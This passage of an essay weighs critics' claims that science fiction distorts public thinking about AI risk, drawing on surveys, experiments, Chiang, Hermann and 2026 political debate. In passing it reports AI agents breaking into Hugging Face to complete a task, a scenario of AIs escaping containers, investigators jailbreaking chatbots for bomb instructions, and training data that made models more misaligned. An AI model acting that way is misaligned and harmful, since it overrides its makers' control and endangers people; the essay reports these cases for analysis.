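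Everyone would answer a survey two weeks before the film, right after it and a month later. The survey would mix the questions about AI with others so that people could not easily guess its purpose. People would estimate the chance that an advanced AI would keep an agreement, and the chance that governments could slow its development. To test Yudkowsky's guess about the Borg, they would also say whether a brain implant would make a person less kind. At least one question should have a correct answer, such as whether copies of an AI model automatically share their thoughts. A wrong answer would be a sign that the story had misled people, while greater fear alone might be reasonable.

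A study with five groups would need roughly 400 people in each, or 2,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. Appel and colleagues had groups of 27 and 29 people, which gave them that chance only for differences of at least about 0.75 standard deviations.

The same experiment could test whether narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, makes the story more persuasive. Absorbed viewers may already differ from the rest, so the researchers could interrupt a random half of each group every few minutes with a small task. If absorption matters, the interrupted viewers' attitudes should change less.

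One short film can't test cultivation, which takes months or years. To test it, researchers could pay volunteers to watch *Voyager* for six months, randomly assigning each person a selection with many Borg episodes or one with none. The streaming service's records would show what each person watched.

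## What critics say fiction gets wrong about AI risk

Surveys and experiments have found that science fiction has only weak and inconsistent effects on what people think about AI. Critics still often say that fiction distorts the debate about AI risk, and they mean at least four different things by it.

- Fiction exaggerates. People are more afraid of AI than they should be, because they have watched it destroy cities.
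- Fiction distracts. People worry about a machine uprising and neglect harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions about loans.
- Fiction makes a real danger look silly. People hear that AI might kill everyone, think of *The Terminator* and stop listening.
- Fiction blames the wrong party. People fear the machine and forget the company that built it.

A film could leave some viewers too frightened of AI and others not frightened enough, if it scares some and makes others laugh, but it can't do both to the same viewer. The complaints about distraction and blame are about what people fear, so they could be right whether people fear AI too much or too little.

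### Is the danger exaggerated?

In September 2026, after a week of alarming news about AI, the journalist Ryan Cooper adapted a joke from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail* in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, complaining that nerds who spread imaginary stories online are "no basis for a system of government". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Both writers mainly criticize stories told by people who work on or worry about AI, rather than Hollywood's.

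Judging whether a story exaggerates a danger requires a separate estimate of how big the danger is. A film can make a disaster far too exciting and still make it seem less likely than it is. If Bostrom is right that sudden extinction is more likely than the invasions shown in films, viewers who feel reassured because the battles are unrealistic are mistaken.

Cooper's demand for evidence is fair, and some already existed when he wrote, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that agents will break rules to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone.

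Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who helped bring the first copyright suits against generative AI companies, says in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that media predictions of an AI catastrophe suffer from the "Skynet fallacy". Since 2024 he has thought that a catastrophe is much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from "sci-fi-style malignant agency". He cites a hypothetical scenario in a *New York Times* article, in which AIs hack their way out of their containers and design an uncontrollable virus. He finds the hacking plausible and says it is already happening, but he objects that such scenarios mainly give people an outlet for their fear and don't help anyone find a realistic change in policy.

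Most researchers who worry about misaligned AI would agree with him about malice, but the two kinds of catastrophe are harder to separate than he suggests. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to pass a test has no ill will toward anyone, yet it is still acting on its own initiative against its makers' wishes.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out everyday harms?

Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection. He thinks the deadlier problem it hides is that the American regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar effect on governments. In 2023, it says, worries about human extinction became the main focus and often eclipsed the "material harms arising from corporate AI control". Attention moved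 away from new laws and from enforcing existing ones.

One subject can distract people from another only if they have to choose between them. A parliamentary committee with three hours for AI has to choose which subjects to cover, but someone who reads about burglars can still check the smoke alarm.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers published their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or promoted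 its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

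The experiments are large and provide strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. But they measured opinions shortly after people read headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also don't test the AI Now Institute's complaint, which is about officials. Someone could test that by counting the hours committees spent on each subject before and after 2023, and the bills that followed.

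A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats the result as an example of a general rule. Economists call two goods complements if people who buy one tend to want the other, like printers and ink. On this view, someone who starts to worry about one harm from AI becomes more likely to worry about another. A single law can also help with both kinds of harm. If developers had to let outsiders inspect a model before release, the inspectors could check it for both bias and a tendency to hack.

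Other researchers think extinction talk doesn't hold the public's attention long enough to distract anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the story involves them personally. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose in response to nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

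That paper appeared in November 2025. Ten months later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and warnings about it dominated AI news for at least a week. People may pay more attention to such a warning when someone gives up a job to make it.

### A danger that sounds silly

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known critics to complain that fiction makes a real danger easy to dismiss. They imagine Roosevelt ignoring the atomic bomb because he has read about it in a novel. In a small example of this, Hoes announced her results on social media by writing that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post calls her phrase obnoxious, but adds that a researcher with that attitude had no wish to defend talk of extinction, which makes her finding more credible.

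Critics fairly complain that calling a claim "sci-fi" lets a speaker reject it without saying which step in the argument is wrong, but there is little evidence that this changes what the public believes. The Budapest students who placed the worst events of science fiction a century or two away may have dismissed a danger because of films, or they may have thought AI would develop slowly. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, support for AI was lowest when an alarming text came with a picture of a menacing film character, so the picture doesn't seem to have made readers dismiss the text.

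Researchers could easily test whether a reference to fiction changes how people judge AI risk. They could give two groups the same account of an AI that deceives its operators, add "as in *The Terminator*" to one group's copy, and ask both groups how likely the scenario is.

### Ted Chiang's strawberry fields

Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that the people who fear superintelligence are describing themselves. The essay begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI given the job of picking strawberries. The AI keeps improving itself until it decides that the best way to get more of them is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields.

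Chiang argues that the strawberry-picking machine lacks insight, by which he means the ability to consider whether what one is doing is a good idea. Most adults have this ability, but he argues that corporations, which are already powerful, do not. Their managers are presumably capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. The machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is also the goal of every technology start-up. The people who imagine the machine assume that nobody could switch it off, and Chiang compares this to how little governments have regulated the internet.

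Ted Chiang says superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems that no human can follow. He argues that Silicon Valley instead imagined a ruthless company, "a devil in their own image".

Chiang thinks the fears are sincere. If the warnings were a trick to divert attention from the technology companies, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg should be giving the loudest ones, but in 2017 Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Nine years later, Zuckerberg was still arguing against a coordinated slowdown. Chiang thinks people prefer these fears because designing a friendly superintelligence is more fun than regulating an industry, just as planning for zombies is more fun than planning for global warming.

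Scott Alexander answered Chiang a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He wrote that a fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways because both work by fusion, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. Likewise, an AI could resemble a greedy company and still be dangerous. Chiang's explanation of why technologists believe AI is dangerous doesn't settle whether they are right.

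The likeness between companies and the feared AI may even make the fear more reasonable. If a company staffed by people capable of insight still behaves as if it had none, a machine trained by that company may do no better, and it has no staff who might object. Chiang says that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. He assumes that intelligence brings good judgement about goals, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

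He is more persuasive about responsibility. A newspaper that reported only the swarm's attack on Hugging Face would have left out OpenAI's failure to respond, which is the part a regulator could most easily do something about.

It is harder to show that fiction is to blame for such omissions. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes blow up the offices of Cyberdyne, the company developing the technology behind Skynet. In *Alien* (1979), a corporation has secretly ordered the ship's android to bring home a deadly creature, and regards the crew as expendable. Yudkowsky and Soares blame AI companies too, and want governments to stop them. The Borg fit Chiang's complaint much better, because no one is shown building them who could be held legally responsible.

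### Metaphor or forecast?

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that science fiction is drama for a human audience, and that people are wrong to treat it as a prediction or an assessment of technology. Drama needs characters, so writers make AI human-like or give it a will of its own, regardless of what real machines can do. Hermann prefers to read fictional AI as a metaphor for the human condition and for political questions that have little to do with technology. In her view, the real risks come from governments and corporations that use AI to score, nudge, exploit and watch people.

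*Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an imaginary film in which people keep robots as household slaves and the hero has to overcome his prejudice against them. The essay argues that such a film does not make viewers think about future robots at all, because the robots stand for underprivileged humans.

The Borg Queen supports Hermann's argument. The screenwriters of *First Contact* created her to solve a problem with the script, so she is no reason to think that a networked AI would have a leader.

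But a story can be both a metaphor and a guess about technology. Readers take *Animal Farm* only as a metaphor, but the telescreens in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* satirised the dictatorships of the 1940s and were also a good guess at what a device that watches its viewers would be like. Hermann's list of real risks is also a little dated. It leaves out machines that act on their own, which seemed reasonable in 2021, but the swarm of July 2026 acted on its own and did not need to be conscious or look human to do it.

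### Four readings of the Borg

Viewers have proposed several things the Borg might be a metaphor for, and each fits some of what happens on screen.

The Collective resembles a totalitarian state, but it doesn't control its members the way one does. Its drones are nearly identical and own nothing, and when it captures Picard it tells him that freedom and self-determination are irrelevant. The Borg also first appeared, in "Q Who", six months before the Berlin Wall opened. But the Collective of 1989 has no dictator, and its drones have no private opinions, so it doesn't need the police and informers that a dictatorship needs.

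The Borg also resemble modern capitalism. They take over rivals and strip them of whatever is useful, which is close to Davies's complaint about the AI industry. Locutus's talk of raising the quality of life could come from a company's annual report. But the Borg have no owners or customers, and the drones don't compete with one another.

A third reading treats the Borg as a model of surveillance, since the other drones hear every thought a drone has. But the Borg have no separate watcher. Each drone also hears everyone else, and when Hugh is cut off in "I, Borg", he misses the voices. People whose phones send data about them to a company have no such access to the company.

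The charge of prejudice against disabled people is different because it concerns how the image might affect real people. A drone's false arm or eyepiece signals lost humanity, but many viewers have artificial limbs or implants themselves. The series as a whole portrays such devices more kindly. The Enterprise's chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, is blind and sees through a device worn over his eyes, and Picard has his artificial heart replaced in the episode broadcast a week after "Q Who". Unlike the drones, Picard and La Forge agreed to their devices, but viewers see the hardware first and cannot tell from a costume whether someone consented.

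These readings can all be reasonable, because each draws on different features of the same episodes. As guides to the future, they would lead people to worry about different things, such as the state, companies, cameras or their own prejudices, and the episodes don't establish which of these deserves the worry. This supports Hermann's view that the Borg aren't a forecast. Comparing them with AI isn't necessarily a mistake, but the comparison is one more reading and needs support from outside *Star Trek*.

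### What stories are good for

Defenders of science fiction say it lets people rehearse a danger before they meet it. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, who thinks speculative stories have "the capacity to serve as a warning" and can connect technology with the humanities. The article acknowledges that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that science fiction is also where people can examine how plausible such a future is.

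A little evidence for the rehearsal theory comes from another kind of disaster, the Covid-19 pandemic. Early in the pandemic, the psychologist Coltan Scrivner and three colleagues asked 310 people about their taste in films and how they were coping. In *Pandemic practice* (2021), they report that fans of horror films were less distressed than other people, and that fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse also felt better prepared. The results are self-reported, and calm people may simply enjoy frightening films more. It is also easier to see what viewers might learn from a film about an epidemic, such as to stock up on food, than from one about the Borg.

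Films can also prompt powerful people to ask useful questions. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like this could really happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In 1984 Reagan signed the first presidential directive on the security of government computers.

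Reagan asked a general who could find out whether the threat in *WarGames* was real, rather than treating the film as evidence. The general's answer would have been just as true if nobody had made the film. If an adviser had told Reagan not to worry because the plot came from Hollywood, the computers would have stayed open to attack.

### Hostile machines in the training text

Stories might also affect the models themselves, which learn from human writing that includes many tales of AI turning on its makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text with different amounts of discussion of AI. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about AI behaving well had a larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned choices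 from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that training text about AI can change how a model behaves, at least in small models that answer questions about imaginary situations. It is weaker evidence against novels, because the researchers added artificial documents written for the purpose, and the remedy they suggest is to add text about well-behaved machines rather than remove stories like *Terminator*.

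### Can old films explain a new fear?

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

People's most common worries about AI in these years had little to do with robot armies. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 66% of American adults were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information, and 56% that it would cost people their jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 77% worried that somebody would use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% that it would put too many people out of work for good. When Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, the largest group,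 27%, mentioned the weakening of human skills and relationships. The film closest to that fear is probably *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything and people have become almost helpless.

*The Terminator* and the Borg were just as familiar in 2022 as in 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why concern rose by 14 points in eight months. The rise probably had more to do with ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022 and was tried by millions of people, and with well-known researchers' public warnings that AI might cause human extinction. A disaster is a less likely cause, because AI had caused few widely known ones by August 2023.

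Pew's figures stop a year before the summer of 2026, and journalists' accounts suggest that people then began to fear different things. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported on 10 September that the backlash had until then centred on tangible problems, such as lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic after about four months because he thought AI companies were racing to build systems they could not control. Amodei called for a slowdown that Saturday. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reported that by the Monday the dangers of AI were becoming a major issue in the American midterm elections.

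Real events explain this change better than films do, but those events include both incidents and warnings. Axios dates the change to a resignation, not to the attack on Hugging Face. Some people in the industry had already blamed the warnings. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that a critic named Baker accused Amodei of fuelling the public's overwhelmingly negative view of AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. Since the warnings were partly about the incidents, a poll would have trouble separating their effects.

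By the end of November, there were more incidents and test results to fear, and *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) listed several. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, posed as attackers and tested four leading chatbots. It took them less than twelve hours each time to get usable instructions for setting off a bomb and for sabotaging the electricity grid. The evaluation company Vals reported that leading models chose civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as targets in simulated combat.

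Kornbluh writes that the preceding weeks had "played like a disaster movie". The comparison suggests that films play a smaller role, in which they may give people a ready-made picture of what an incident means, so that it frightens them more or they remember it longer. If so, fear should rise more after an incident among people who know the films well than among people who don't. The Budapest interviews suggest that people who don't know the films would be hard to find.

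### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

That September, American politicians used an older story, Frankenstein, to argue for new rules. In Hale (2026), *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, the argument is that the people who made AI say they are losing control of it, so lawmakers should act before the midterms.

Vice President JD Vance used the Frankenstein story to argue against new rules. According to Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026), he was speaking at an AI summit in Los Angeles and aimed his remarks at Amodei, who wanted Washington to coordinate control of AI, even with China. In Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), Vance asked why people at the frontier of AI announced that they had built Frankenstein and then proposed "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're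 building Frankenstein, stop," he told them, adding that if it was too late, they should build defences against it. He complained that companies were desperate for tools to protect themselves from the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models but couldn't get them.

Vance took a milder position than President Donald Trump, who had just called the recent concern about AI a hoax and any effort to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's appeal was "not about regulatory capture", meaning that Amodei was not trying to get rules that favour his own company. But *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance described AI companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" and told Americans that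 they "should not be scared". In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) sees Vance's half-sceptical manner as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

Unlike Skynet or the Borg, Frankenstein's monster has a maker whom people can hold responsible, and Vance holds the companies responsible. It is reasonable to demand that someone who believes a product may be catastrophic stop making it, but one company stopping would not end the arms race, and Amodei was asking for rules that would bind all the competitors. Vance also asks for defensive tools, but a model that can find a flaw for a company to repair can usually find the same flaw for an attacker.

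Mary Shelley's 1818 novel Frankenstein gives some support to both sides. Frankenstein, a student, makes a nameless creature. He later starts building it a companion, but he stops because he fears the pair might breed, and tears the unfinished body apart. The first creature is still at large, and it kills his best friend and then his bride. Frankenstein finally asks a magistrate in Geneva to use the full power of the state to catch it, and the magistrate politely answers that this is probably impossible.
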